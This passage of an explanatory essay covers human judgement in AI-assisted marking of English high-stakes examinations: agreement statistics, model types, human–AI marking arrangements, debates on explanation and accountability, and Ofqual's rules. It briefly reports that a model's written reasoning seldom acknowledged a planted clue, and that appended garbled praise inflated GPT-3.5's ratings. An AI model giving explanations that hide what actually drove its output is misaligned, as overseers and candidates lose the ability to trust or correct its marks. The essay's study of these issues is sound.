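# Human judgement in the AI-assisted marking of high-stakes examinations

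## How high-stakes work is marked and where AI can enter

A high-stakes examination is one whose result decides something important for the candidate, such as a university place, a licence to practise or a visa. Markers, also called examiners, turn each essay, proof or spoken answer into a number using a mark scheme, the written criteria for awarding marks. Many studies call the mark scheme a rubric.

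AI marking, in which a trained model produces the marks, is older than the current wave of AI. Automated essay scoring is well established in the Graduate Record Examination, used for postgraduate admission, and in the TOEFL test of English, as Williamson notes in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that the English regulator Ofqual published in January 2026. Those tests could justify a purpose-built scoring engine. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can produce a mark for almost any answer, given a mark scheme, so the question of what people should still do now arises in nearly every written subject.

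England is a convenient example because Ofqual publishes a good deal about how its exams are marked. Pupils there take GCSEs at about 16 and A levels at about 18, and the AS is a shorter qualification offered alongside the A level. According to Ofqual's annual delivery report (2025), more than 1.3 million students produced over 17 million scripts in summer 2025, and four examination boards filled around 73,000 examiner contracts to mark them. In *Ofqual*, an article for the newspaper Schools Week, Booth gave figures of 70,000 markers and 15 million scripts for an earlier summer. The 2025 figures average about 230 scripts per contract, all to be marked between the early-summer papers and the August results.

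### One essay, from mark scheme to appeal

Suppose a candidate handwrites an answer to an A-level history question worth 25 marks. The exam board began work on the question paper and its mark scheme more than a year earlier. A mark scheme can name the correct word for a one-word answer or list the points that earn credit for a short explanation. A history essay usually needs a levels-based scheme, which describes several levels of performance and gives each a range of marks. The examiner decides which level best fits the essay and then chooses a mark within its range.

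The next step is standardisation, the training and testing that get all examiners to apply the mark scheme in the same way. Most examiners are current or former teachers, with an average of 20 years' teaching and 10 years' examining experience, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026). Every examiner, however experienced, must mark a sample of real answers to the required standard before marking live work.

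Exam boards scan scripts so that examiners can mark them on screen, as they did for 97.7% of GCSE, AS and A-level scripts in 2025. On many papers, the software sends examiners single questions, so one examiner may mark a candidate's history essay while several others mark the remaining answers. None of them sees the candidate's name or school. Splitting up the paper also reduces the halo effect, in which a marker's opinion of a candidate's earlier answers influences how they mark the next one. Schools Week's *Inside the exams factory* attributes this finding to a 2014 Ofqual study.

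During marking, the board tests its examiners with seed scripts, for which senior examiners have already agreed a "definitive" mark. The software slips these into an examiner's queue at unpredictable moments. According to *Marking consistency metrics (2016)*, an Ofqual study, examiners continue marking if their mark is within a permitted distance of the definitive one, called the tolerance, and may be given guidance, retrained or stopped if it is not. With a tolerance of three marks, a seed worth 17 would pass at anything from 14 to 20. For the few papers still marked by hand, examiners send samples to a senior colleague instead. The board can adjust the marks of an examiner who is consistently harsh or generous, but if the marking is erratic, it stops the examiner and reviews the work already done.

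These checks assess the examiner's marking overall, but usually not the mark on our candidate's essay. A second person will probably never read that essay unless it is included in a quality check or the school challenges the result. The boards do not have the time or money to double-mark every script. Any arrangement involving AI therefore has to be compared with a system in which one trained examiner, monitored by others, usually decides the mark on an essay alone.

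Once marking is nearly complete, senior examiners compare the standard of work with previous years' and recommend the grade boundaries. Results come out in August, and a school that suspects a mistake can ask for a review. Under the rules in Ofqual's *Review of marking for GCSE, AS and A Level results* (2026), a reviewer checks the original marking for errors and reports within 20 days, or 15 if a university place depends on it. The mark can go up or down. A dissatisfied school can then appeal to the board, and after that to Ofqual, which checks whether the board followed its own procedures but does not re-mark the work.

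It took time to settle what counts as an error. *Making a mark* (2014), by the regulator Ofqual, observed that most challenges that succeeded near a grade boundary did so because a second, usually senior, examiner's opinion replaced the first one's. The marks differed by one or two on average, which was within the tolerance the board had already allowed. Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) then tested other procedures, including one that discards a second mark within, say, three of the original and another in which the reviewer marks a clean copy. The rules that took effect in 2016 tell reviewers to change a mark only where they find an error, and Ofqual's *Distinguishing between marking errors and differences of opinion* (2017) reported that reviewers had been able to tell errors from differences of opinion.

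In summer 2025 schools challenged 4.6% of all GCSE, AS and A-level grades, and the boards changed 1.1%, according to *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level (2025)*. At AS and A level, reviewers left 55.7% of the marks they checked unchanged and moved 18.9% by a single mark. The 1.1% is not an error rate, because schools choose which grades to challenge and pay a fee if the grade doesn't change. Nobody has much reason to query a mark that is too generous, and fewer than one in a thousand challenged grades went down. A reviewer who would have given 15 is also supposed to leave a defensible 17 unchanged.

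### Reliability, validity and honest disagreement

That defensible 17 raises the question of what a correct mark for an essay would be. Two ideas help here. Reliability is how far the same work would get the same mark again, from the same marker or another. Classical test theory, the traditional mathematics of examinations, defines it for a whole set of marks:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of the marks actually awarded

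A candidate's true score is the average mark they would get over endless repetitions of the assessment. If awarded marks have a variance of 25, and differences between candidates' true scores account for 20 of it, reliability is 0.8 and the remaining fifth of the variance is noise.

Validity is how far the evidence supports reading the mark as a measure of the construct, the knowledge or skill that the examination is meant to test. A program that awarded one mark for every 40 words would be perfectly reliable but worthless as a test of history. A board could make history marking almost perfectly consistent by setting only multiple-choice questions, but the examination would no longer test whether candidates can build an argument. *Review of quality of marking in exams (2013)*, an interim report by Ofqual, accepts that marks can never be totally reliable if examinations are to test the right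 skills in the right way.

This could happen with our essay. Suppose it shows wide knowledge but has a thin conclusion. One examiner, who gives more weight to the knowledge, puts it at the bottom of the fourth level and gives 16. Another, who thinks judgement is the point of studying history, puts it near the top of the third and gives 14. Both have read every line and applied the scheme. A scheme that combines several qualities into one mark allows this difference, because quite different essays can receive the same mark and the examiner has to decide how far strengths make up for weaknesses. An examiner who gave a different mark because they missed the last page, however, would have made an error.

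The room for disagreement between examiners varies widely by subject. When Ofqual compared examiners' marks on seeds with the definitive marks, the chance of an exact match on a question was about 95% in physics and 50% in English, as Schools Week reported in *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade*. That headline overstates the evidence, because "definitive" is the boards' ordinary term for the senior examiner's mark, and another mark may be just as legitimate. *How reliable are exam grades?*, from the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, makes the same criticism of the popular claim that one grade in four is wrong, which rests on a later study in the same series. The criticism is fair, but it does not help a candidate who misses a grade by one mark and would have got it from an equally good examiner.

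Researchers can measure how accurately AI marks questions with one right answer, but for essays they can mostly measure how well it agrees with human markers, who agree only moderately with each other.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of scripts on which two markers give the same mark. It has two faults: it ignores how much agreement would turn up by luck, and it treats a gap of one mark like a gap of ten. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), one of the commonest statistics in studies of AI marking, deals with both. For a scale with *k* possible marks,

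QWK = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *O*ᵢⱼ) ÷ (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *E*ᵢⱼ), with *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)² ÷ (*k* − 1)²

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the share of scripts to which the first marker gave mark *i* and the second gave mark *j*. *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected if each marker gave every mark as often as they actually did, but independently of the other. It equals the first marker's overall share of *i* multiplied by the second's overall share of *j*. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ grows with the square of the gap between the two marks, so a five-mark disagreement counts 25 times as much as a one-mark disagreement. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement no better than chance gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value.

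With only two outcomes, pass and fail, every disagreement has the same weight, and QWK becomes ordinary kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two markers agree on 80 of 100 candidates and each passes half the candidates, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. If each instead passes 90%, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is −0.02 ÷ 0.18, or about −0.11.

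| Of 100 candidates | Both pass | One passes, the other fails | Both fail | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each marker passes 50 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Each marker passes 90 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | −0.11 |

In the second row, each marker fails ten candidates, but the markers never fail the same one. A licensing examination that most people pass is meant to identify the few who should not practise, yet even 80% agreement can mean that the markers agree on none of the candidates to fail.

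QWK depends on how widely candidates' marks are spread as well as on how closely the markers agree. When two markers have the same average and the same spread of marks, the formula reduces to 1 − D ÷ (2V), where D is the mean squared gap between their marks and V is the variance of the marks. Suppose the typical gap (the root mean square) is two marks. Among candidates whose marks have a standard deviation of 4, QWK is 1 − 4 ÷ 32, or 0.875. Among a more even group with a standard deviation of 2, it is 1 − 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. A QWK from one examination therefore can't be compared directly with a QWK from another, and the human–human figure on the same scripts is usually the fairer comparison.

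### How a machine arrives at a mark

The oldest form of automated marking hardly counts as AI. If the answer is "oxygen", a program checks for that word or any misspelling the principal examiner has decided to accept. Longer answers need a trained model, and Williamson's comparison table covers four types of model.

A feature-based engine begins by measuring features of the text, such as its length or range of vocabulary, and may use well over a thousand of them. Developers fit a statistical model to answers that examiners have already marked, to find the weights that best reproduce the examiners' marks. The engine then applies those weights to a new essay's measurements to calculate its mark. An expert can follow the whole calculation, and the same essay always gets the same mark. Developers must decide whether to include features like length, which have little to do with the construct but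 may bring the engine's marks closer to the examiners'.

A deep neural network trained on human marks does not use the hand-picked list. It turns the text into numbers and passes them through many layers of parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs come close to the examiners' marks. The network is still consistent, but even its designers cannot tell from the parameters why an essay got 16. It takes further investigation to tell whether the features behind the mark have anything to do with history.

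Fine-tuning starts with a language model that has already learned patterns of language from a vast amount of text. Developers train it further on marked answers until it can sort new answers into mark points. The board controls the marked answers but not the original text, which it usually can't inspect. Williamson notes that a fine-tuned model may not give the same answer the same mark twice.

A board can prompt a language model to mark answers without training it for the task. The board supplies the question, the mark scheme and the candidate's answer, perhaps with a few marked examples, and the model generates a mark as text. The scheme stays in the prompt as an instruction and does not become part of the model. The model's output for the same answer can vary between runs, even on the setting meant to prevent this, and the provider may update the model without announcing it. The model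 is not trained on a large set of examiners' marks, so it cannot pick up examiners' biases that way, though a few marked examples in the prompt might introduce some. It may still have biases from its original training text.

The prompted model is the one that fits the English timetable, even though that description makes it look the least suitable for a high-stakes examination. Boards write new questions for every session and almost never try them out first, so no marked answers exist on the day of the exam. Examiners would have to mark a sizeable batch of answers to a question before an engine trained for it could start, all within the same few summer weeks. General-purpose engines avoid this delay, but they still tend to mark essays less well than engines trained on the particular task.

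Handwriting is a further obstacle for all four types. Most English candidates write on paper, so software has to turn the scan into text before any of these models can mark it. Newer recognition software, which is built on language models, may replace an unusual word with a common one or silently correct a mistake that the examiner may need to see.

### Five arrangements of people and AI

How the machine computes a mark is separate from what the board does with it. A board could use the same prompted model to decide a candidate's grade outright or only to catch an examiner's slips. Most proposals use one of five arrangements, which differ in who sees the script, when they see it, and whose mark counts.

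| Arrangement | What the AI does | What people see, and when | Whose mark counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as sole marker | Marks every script | Overall statistics during marking; a script only if someone challenges the result | The AI's |
| AI as primary marker, people sampling | Marks every script | A sample of scripts, after the AI has marked them | The AI's, except where a sampled script leads to a correction |
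| AI as primary marker with routing | Marks most scripts and passes on the doubtful ones | Only the scripts passed on to them, before results | The AI's on most scripts, the examiner's on the rest |
| Person and AI marking independently | Marks every script without the examiner's mark | Every script, without the AI's mark; a senior examiner sees both marks where they are far apart | A combination of the two, or the senior examiner's |
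| Person as primary marker, AI checking | Produces a comparison mark for each script | Every script, before any AI mark appears; a senior examiner sees the scripts that the comparison flags | The examiner's, unless a senior examiner changes it |

According to Williamson, Ofqual's current rules do not allow AI as the sole or primary marker, so the first three arrangements are hypothetical for now in the examinations Ofqual regulates. If AI were the sole marker, a board could still employ people to check the distribution of marks for anything odd, but nobody would read our candidate's essay before the grade was issued.

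Sampling brings human readers back into the marking, but it changes nothing for most candidates, because their scripts are not in the sample. The board also faces a hard decision if a sampled essay has clearly been given the wrong mark and no one can explain why. Williamson asks whether examiners would then have to re-mark every response. If the board finds the cause, it can re-mark only the affected scripts, but on an essay paper those candidates will in practice have been marked against slightly different criteria from everyone else.

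Routing directs examiners' time to particular scripts, usually those on which the AI's confidence is low or which have features the AI is known to handle badly. Because it deliberately treats scripts differently, it has the same fairness problem as a partial re-mark.

When an examiner and an AI mark a script independently, neither has access to the other's mark. The board decides beforehand how large a difference between the marks it will accept. It might average the two marks if they fall within that limit, but another examiner reads the script if they don't. The most familiar human version is double marking, in which a second examiner does the marking that the AI does here.

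AI checking can look almost identical to a system in which the AI's mark counts towards the candidate's total, because in both the examiner marks without seeing the AI's mark. When AI is only checking, its mark never counts. A large gap between the two marks sends the script to a senior examiner or shows that the examiner needs retraining. Seeds, a handful of scripts with known marks, are already used to identify examiners who need retraining, but AI could be used to check everything an examiner marks.

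A board could also have an examiner review every AI mark. Williamson sees no gain in efficiency from this, and a risk of anchoring, where seeing the AI's mark influences the examiner's own judgement. To avoid this, the board could hide the AI's mark until the examiner has decided on one, but the examiner would then have to do all the work of marking the essay.

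## The view that a person must judge every candidate's work

The strictest view is that no mark should count until a person has read the candidate's work and decided what it is worth. Of the five arrangements of people and AI, this view allows only AI checking and independent marking by both. An examiner who just clicks through the AI's marks and approves them does not meet this standard. Williamson cites legal research that treats the AI as the decision-maker whenever a person automatically applies its decisions.

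English regulation is close to this view, since Ofqual requires human judgement in marking decisions and expects assessors to understand the criteria they apply. But most of the researchers whose arguments support the view would accept a system in which a person does not judge every script.

### Understanding what the candidate wrote

Examiners can understand what they read, and Williamson thinks they can fall back on this ability in every kind of marking. Bad markers have it as well as good ones, whatever short cuts they take.

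Suto and Greatorex, whose research Williamson summarises, identified four strategies that examiners use when marking. In matching, the examiner compares what is on the answer line with the correct response. In scanning, they search the whole answer for a required element. Evaluating and scrutinising are slower, and involve thinking about what the answer means and whether its facts and logic are sound. An examiner may switch between strategies on the same question. A strong answer that follows the mark scheme may need only matching, but a long or unexpected one needs more thought.

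This is a reason to want every script, not only the hard ones, read by someone who understands it, because nobody knows which answers are unexpected before reading them. Suppose our history candidate argues a case that the mark scheme's writers never considered. An examiner who has been ticking off familiar points for an hour can stop and ask whether the case is any good. A routing system would first have to detect that the answer is unusual, and language models' reported confidence is not always reliable. The argument is much weaker for a multiple-choice paper, where the academic judgement went into writing the questions and the answer key.

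Also, an examiner who can understand an essay has not necessarily understood it. Bennett and Zhang (2016), in *Validity and Automated Scoring*, ask for stronger evidence when an automated score stands alone than when it only checks a person's score. But according to Williamson, they doubt that anyone could fully establish the validity of human marking. Agreement with examiners therefore cannot be the only test of an automated system, and arguably should not be the main one.

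Researchers disagree about whether language models understand anything. Sceptics call them "stochastic parrots", which string together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. Williamson leans towards the sceptics. She describes a study in which a model gave good directions around New York without forming a sound map of the streets, and did much worse once the researchers introduced detours. Morley and Walland (2025), in *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking*, think the parrot label is too crude. They cite research that looked inside Claude, Anthropic's language model, as it wrote rhyming couplets, and found that it planned ahead, choosing a rhyme before writing the line. Morley and Walland conclude that models have a rich understanding of language, but one very different from ours.

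Their evidence for the difference is that models fall for tricks that wouldn't fool an examiner. In one experiment, researchers added four words of garbled praise to the end of a text summary, and GPT-3.5's average rating rose from 3.02 to 4.85 out of 5. But GPT-3.5 is an old model, and it was rating summaries rather than examination answers. Today's models reason very well, so they can probably follow an 18-year-old's argument about the causes of a war. It remains unclear whether they follow it the way an examiner does, and whether a difference would affect the marks.

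There is also a version of the argument that no improvement in AI could refute. Williamson mentions Hinchcliffe's philosophical account, in which academic judgement is a mental activity directed at the product of someone else's mental activity. On this account, anything without concepts can calculate a mark but cannot judge. This may be right about the word "judge", but it is little help to an examination board. If a system without concepts awarded the same marks as a panel of senior examiners would have, we could not tell from the definition alone what the candidates had lost.

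### Explanations that people can trust

Morley and Walland, who work at the exam provider Cambridge University Press & Assessment, are mainly concerned with whether an AI's marks can be explained. They imagine an examiner who is overseeing an AI marker and notices that its marks on some seed scripts are wrong, but can't find out why. If a human marker had made the same mistakes, a team leader could ask them why.

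A human examiner could explain the mark. Their annotations show where in the essay they found what the mark scheme rewards, and the level descriptors supply a rationale for the mark. Morley and Walland call this a "local explanation", meaning an explanation of one particular result. The team leader has grounds to believe it because the board has trained and standardised the examiner, who shares a professional culture with colleagues and is part of a chain of accountability that runs up to the regulator. Morley and Walland describe the result of this system as a "bedrock of trust".

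People can also get explanations of a model's marks, but with more difficulty. Tools called LIME and SHAP alter the words of an answer and measure how the output changes, which gives each word a score for its influence on the mark. They don't show how words and phrases worked together, which is most of what matters in an essay. Researchers can also search inside a model for the patterns that represent a concept. This could in principle show whether the model had rewarded an essay for its argument or its length, but it takes specialist skill and a lot of computing, and the results so far are incomplete.

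It is easy to ask the model why it gave 16, but its answer will be believable whether or not it is true. Anthropic tested the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, by giving it the same questions with and without a clue to the answer. On one set of questions, when the clue changed the model's response, its reasoning acknowledged the clue only about 30% of the time.

That is a serious weakness in a marker, though Morley and Walland's comparison favours the examiners. They compare the AI of June 2025 with "well-functioning" human marking, and they trust the examiner's account provided the examiner is honest. They report no matching experiment that plants an irrelevant clue in a script and checks whether examiners admit to using it. Even an honest examiner might be wrong about their own reasons, and probably wouldn't know if a candidate's weak first answer had made the second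 look worse.

Morley and Walland also do not conclude that a person must read every script. They advise developers to build in explanation tools and tests for bias, and discuss what boards should do "if or when" they adopt AI marking. Their argument supports trusting an examiner's reasons more than a model's, but it does not support banning marks that no examiner has given.

### Responsibility for a stranger's result

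Examiners may also care about getting the result right for a candidate they will never meet. Drawing on Walland's earlier research into remote marking, Morley and Walland suggest that examiners internalise the expectations of the system around them. They say that this, together with empathy, might strengthen examiners' commitment to the students, and that teaching experience might strengthen it further. Whether such commitment makes marks fairer is a question for studies of examiners' behaviour. Whatever those studies find, it matters morally that an examiner who discovers they skipped a page can regret it and answer for it to the team leader. Nobody can hold a model to account in that way, even if its mark was better.

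Of the sources here, Sethi and Hidayat's (2026) editorial on medical examinations, *The Essential Role of Human Oversight*, comes closest to the full view. They want educators to keep authority over assessment, with AI supporting professional judgement but never replacing it. They see assessment in medicine as a moral responsibility because a decision to pass someone affects patients' safety. They write that algorithms "cannot authentically discern empathy, integrity, or moral judgment".

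Sethi and Hidayat are referring to the candidate's empathy in that sentence. They claim that AI cannot detect the qualities that make a good doctor; whether the marker needs those qualities is a separate question. They use Miller's pyramid, a four-level model of clinical competence: knowing the facts, knowing how to apply them, showing how in a real or simulated setting, and doing it in practice. They accept that AI can reasonably support assessment at the lower two levels, where it may save time and reduce personal bias, but they object to using it at the upper two. In an OSCE, a practical examination in which candidates carry out clinical tasks at a series of stations, an examiner may have to decide whether a student broke bad news kindly. According to Sethi and Hidayat, studies of AI in OSCEs have found that it disagrees with human assessors and misses nuances of communication. They add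 that most systems learn mainly from data from the Global North, so a student in Pakistan who shows respect in a locally normal way could lose marks for it.

All of these are faults in performance that better AI or better data could fix. Sethi and Hidayat also ask whether anyone can judge empathy from visible behaviour alone. This is a good question, but it applies equally to the examiner at the station, who sees and hears only what the student says and does. A person who has been comforted and brushed off many times may read that behaviour better than a model can, but this too is a claim about accuracy, which someone could test. Testing could not settle whether they are right to insist on accountability. If an examination passes a dangerous doctor, the public will want to know who decided that this person was fit to practise, and naming a model would be a poor answer.

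### Being read by a person

A candidate who has worked towards an examination for two years might feel entitled to a human marker, however accurate AI marking is. Writers on education sometimes put this in terms of a social contract, but the accounts that Williamson discusses include no promise of human marking. In Baird and colleagues' account, people submit to standardised tests because employers and universities will value the results. In Newton's, students who acquire more competence are promised more or better opportunities. A board could keep both promises while using AI to award marks, as long as everyone still trusted the grades.

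Requiring a human reader depends on a further claim, that candidates are owed recognition by another person. Wheeler (2025), in *Reimagining Assessment in Practice*, comes close to making this claim. He argues that automated grading and surveillance erode the trust, dialogue and "mutual recognition" between students and teachers, and that good assessment depends on people judging, caring and making meaning together.

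Wheeler is writing about universities, where the person marking an essay may know the student and discuss it with them afterwards. In public examinations, scripts are anonymous and often split among several examiners, so even now nobody need see a candidate's work as a whole. Candidates usually receive a grade without comments. AI marking would therefore remove little of the contact that university students may have with their markers.

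The view still has some force, at least for essays, because an essay is addressed to a reader. The candidate in our history examination is trying to persuade someone that one cause of a war mattered more than another, and it is a little strange to set that task if no person will read the essay. This concern applies much less to a chemical equation. Surveys and focus groups could show how many candidates share it, but someone could think it important even if most candidates were happy with a quick and accurate grade.

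### If AI marked as well as the best examiners

Suppose that a future model gives the marks a panel of senior examiners would give. It gives no credit for garbled praise, it recognises an original argument, and independent tests show that the reasons it states are the ones that produced its marks. Much of the case for human marking would then no longer apply, including the practical worries about understanding and the complaints that a model's explanations are unreliable and that it can't tell a kind doctor from a brusque one.

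Two claims do not depend on how good the marks are, so better marking cannot refute them. One is that a person should have taken responsibility for each mark, and the other is that a candidate deserves to have a person read their work.

If the claims hold however accurate the AI is, they also hold when the AI is more accurate than the examiners. Anyone who insists on a human reader purely for the sake of recognition therefore has to accept that some candidates will miss a grade the AI would rightly have given them, and perhaps lose a university place as a result. In a licensing examination, marking errors could harm patients, who have no part in the relationship between examiner and candidate. A defender can say that the loss is worth bearing when the difference in accuracy is small, but this is much harder to argue when the difference is large.

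### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) challenge the argument from explanation more directly in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They suspect that people expect too much transparency from AI because they overestimate how much they get from each other. Much human judgement depends on hunches and first impressions, and people are often mistaken about their own motives and good at inventing better ones afterwards. A lender, for example, may favour a well-groomed applicant without realising it, then give a respectable reason that had little to do with the decision.

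Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions. But the reasons people give one another are short and serve to justify an action. Someone who has deliberated for months about a house or a career will usually explain the choice in a few sentences. Nobody asks for a description of their brain, and Zerilli and colleagues see no reason to ask for the equivalent from a machine. If a team leader accepts "top of level three, because the judgement comes late and has little support" from an examiner, the same sentence should be enough from an AI.

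People in testing have made similar points. Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* observes that we implicitly trust people who know the subject and have been trained to score the question, although we do not fully understand how they do it. It asks whether a machine's method is necessarily wrong because it is different. A research bulletin from ETS, the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL, acknowledges that what goes on in a rater's mind "is not well known". It says that admissions and licensing tests typically use more than one rater because of the limitations of human scoring. Those tests get a second opinion instead of requiring the first marker to be more transparent.

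Morley and Walland anticipate this objection. They grant that the brain is in some sense a black box and that people overrate their understanding of one another. They reply that people still have a lifelong practical skill in working out what others think, and that researchers can study examiners' behaviour without knowing how neurons work. This addresses the brain's opacity better than it addresses the problem of invented reasons, because our ordinary skill at reading people is likely to miss a rationalisation that is fluent and sincere.

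Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, has a better answer to that problem. When people give a reason for what they did, they often then adjust their behaviour to fit it. Suppose an examiner tells her team leader that she put an essay in level three because its judgement lacked support. Even if she made that up on the spot, she has now committed herself to a standard, and she is likely to look for support in the next essay's judgement. Over a few hundred scripts, the reason can become a true account of how she marks. If a model produces the same sentence about one script, nothing makes it apply that standard to the next unless someone has built the system to do so.

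Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that people and AI are equally opaque, but argues that they are opaque in different ways. Hidden human processes are fairly stable and similar from person to person, while those of AI systems vary and change quickly. People will go on being prejudiced in predictable ways, but an AI might develop new prejudices. The argument fits marking well, because boards know that examiners can be harsh or erratic and designed seeds and tolerances with such failings in mind. A model could have a fault that nobody has thought to look for, and it could affect every script in the country, whereas an examiner's faults affect only the scripts he or she marks.

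A further reply is that comparing a mind with a network leaves out the world around the mind. An examiner's hunch that an essay belongs in level four comes from years of teaching and from a standardisation exercise in which senior colleagues showed what level four looks like. Someone could explain the mark by studying the norms the examiner learned this way, even if the examiner couldn't put the explanation into words. A model's training also contains human choices, but the model doesn't absorb a profession's standards by taking part in the profession.

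### Every script, or a well-run institution?

These replies justify treating AI differently from people, but they don't show that a person has to read every script. Hill himself allows that the difference might disappear if there were one kind of AI that changed slowly and had a long, predictable record. A board could move towards that by freezing a model and monitoring it over several examination sessions. The point about reasons that bind future conduct applies most strongly to the senior examiners who set the standard for everyone else. And if the institution around an examiner's mark makes it intelligible, the institution might also make marks from another source intelligible.

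Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, make the most developed case that justification by the institution is enough. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which show that the act was right. In their view, an AI decision needs only normative reasons. Doctors and patients trust paracetamol without a full account of how it works, because they trust the trials and the regulators behind it. Similarly, an appeal court asks whether the reasons in the judgment are sound, not what really moved the trial judge. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* makes the same argument about administrative law, where the purpose of an explanation is to justify the decision and the process, and what was in the official's mind is irrelevant.

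English examinations already work like Babic and colleagues' appeal court, in that a reviewer leaves a defensible mark alone and doesn't need to find out what the examiner was thinking. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) defines accountability as an obligation to justify one's conduct to someone, with a possible sanction if the justification is inadequate. The board is accountable to the candidate in this sense, since the candidate deals with the board and doesn't know who the examiner was.

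Philosophers also disagree about what explanation the board would owe. Some hold that any organisation that automates decisions about people's opportunities must be able to explain and justify those decisions in terms the public can assess. Da Silva (2023), writing about medicine, replies that the most plausible form of this demand is for reasons why the AI is permitted at all, which an organisation could give without explaining each output. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose that those responsible for a system explain its goal and show, with evidence, how far the system achieves it. An examination board might do this by publishing the construct the AI is supposed to mark and the AI's results on scripts with agreed marks.

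Those who want a person to judge every script can still object that, if AI were the sole marker, almost all marks would be given without any person ever having a reason for them. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* compares public decision-makers to solicitors, whose clients often take advice without hearing all the reasoning behind it. This is acceptable because the solicitor is ready to explain, but a solicitor can do so because they have already thought about the client's case. A reviewer dealing with a challenge to an AI's mark would be thinking about the essay for the first time, and most essays would never reach a reviewer because schools challenge only a small share of grades.

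Babic and colleagues could answer that a good reason is just as good when given late. That is fair for essays whose marks are challenged, but a candidate whose mark is wrong but plausible may never think to challenge it. Reading a sample of scripts before results come out would help to expose a systematic fault in the marking, but it would probably miss a single brilliant essay that the AI had misread. Every such essay has a chance of being noticed only if a person reads every script, and does so attentively.

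The institutional alternative also depends on people who mark. Senior examiners set the marks on seed scripts and settle disputes, and they learned to do this by reading a great many answers. Williamson lists the loss of this expertise among the risks of using AI. A board that handed over all its marking might, after some years, have nobody left who could tell whether the AI marked well. To prevent that, it would have to keep many examiners marking regularly, though they could do so without reading every script.

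## The view that people should mark and AI should check them

Examiners could keep marking every script while AI looks for their mistakes. The exam board would keep its markers' expertise, and no grade would depend on a mark given only by a machine. This is the use of AI in marking that Ofqual encourages. It suits anyone who thinks examiners make too many mistakes but doesn't trust AI enough to let its marks count.

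### How Ofqual arrived at its rule

In September 2023, Ofqual wrote to all awarding organisations (the exam boards and other bodies that offer qualifications) that AI could not be the sole marker of students' work. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* (2023) passed this rule on to schools and colleges, with the definition it rests on. Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of ...", using criteria to judge what a learner has achieved. AI is not a person, so AI alone cannot be an assessor. Gateway added that the rule also covered work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

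Ofqual (2024) published its reasons the following April, in *Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence in the qualifications sector*. One is that its regulations require human judgement in marking decisions. The other is precautionary, since bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how marks are decided could make the results unfair. Better AI could address the second reason, but the first would still apply unless Ofqual changed its rules or interpreted them differently. The policy says that Ofqual may add, remove or amend rules, and that it would need more evidence before it could accept AI as a sole marker.

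The policy does not forbid all automatic marking. Following a government white paper, Ofqual counts a system as AI if it is "adaptive", meaning that it can go beyond its original purpose, and "autonomous", meaning that it can make decisions without a person. A program that applies fixed rules written by experts, like the one that looks for the word "oxygen", is neither. An essay-scoring engine is harder to classify, because its weights are learned from marked answers rather than chosen by experts, but a board could freeze them before the examination.

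In a January 2026 working paper for Ofqual, Williamson raised another difficulty. The regulations require marking to take account of all the admissible evidence in a candidate's work, but a board that feeds a whole essay into a language model cannot show, without further investigation, that the model used more than the first half. Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for AI marking under the right conditions, but finds that the evidence does not support a general case for it, so each qualification would need evidence about its own candidates, questions and construct.

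Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), a blog post published with the paper, says more bluntly that AI is promising for quality assurance and for training new markers but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Ofqual's chief regulator, Bauckham (2026), wrote in *Ofqual boss* on the same day that even a technically perfect system would fail if people did not understand it or know who was responsible when it went wrong. Both pieces leave room for Ofqual to change its position. The blog post's verdict applies "for the moment", and both say that students "currently" expect trained examiners to mark their work. The working paper names GPT-5 as the latest model, but newer ones have since come out, so its account of what AI can do is already a little dated.

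Ofqual replaced its 2024 policy on 16 July 2026. The new summary on its website mentions efficiency, productivity and growth, which the earlier summary did not, and includes a promise to "enable safe AI driven innovation". The rule on marking still seems to be in place. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from an association of teachers of deaf children, quotes the regulator's statement that "our regulatory approach remains the same".

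### What "sole marker" leaves open

The 2024 policy rules out AI as a sole marker. Williamson mostly uses the same wording, but in one passage she writes that AI as a "sole or primary marker" would not comply, and cites the 2024 policy for it. The difference matters if an AI gives our history essay 16 and an examiner then reads the essay and confirms or changes the mark, because the AI is then the primary marker but not the sole one. A board could argue that this satisfies the policy, since a person made the final decision, but on Williamson's wording it would not comply. The policy has more authority than a working paper meant to encourage discussion, but a cautious board would probably ask Ofqual before trying it.

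It is also unclear whether the rule against AI as the sole marker applies to each answer or only to the overall mark. Williamson's summary refers to AI as the sole means of determining "a student's mark". If AI marked the short answers on a paper and examiners marked the essays, people would have contributed to every candidate's total, but nobody would have judged the short answers. Specialists might monitor the statistics for those answers, but that may not count as human review. Williamson leaves this open, saying that how much human involvement is enough for accountability remains a key question for the regulator.

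AI checking avoids these problems as long as the AI only picks out scripts that need another look. Ofqual's definition of an assessor covers people who review marking as well as people who mark, so on a plain reading a person must also do the review.

### From two marks to a review

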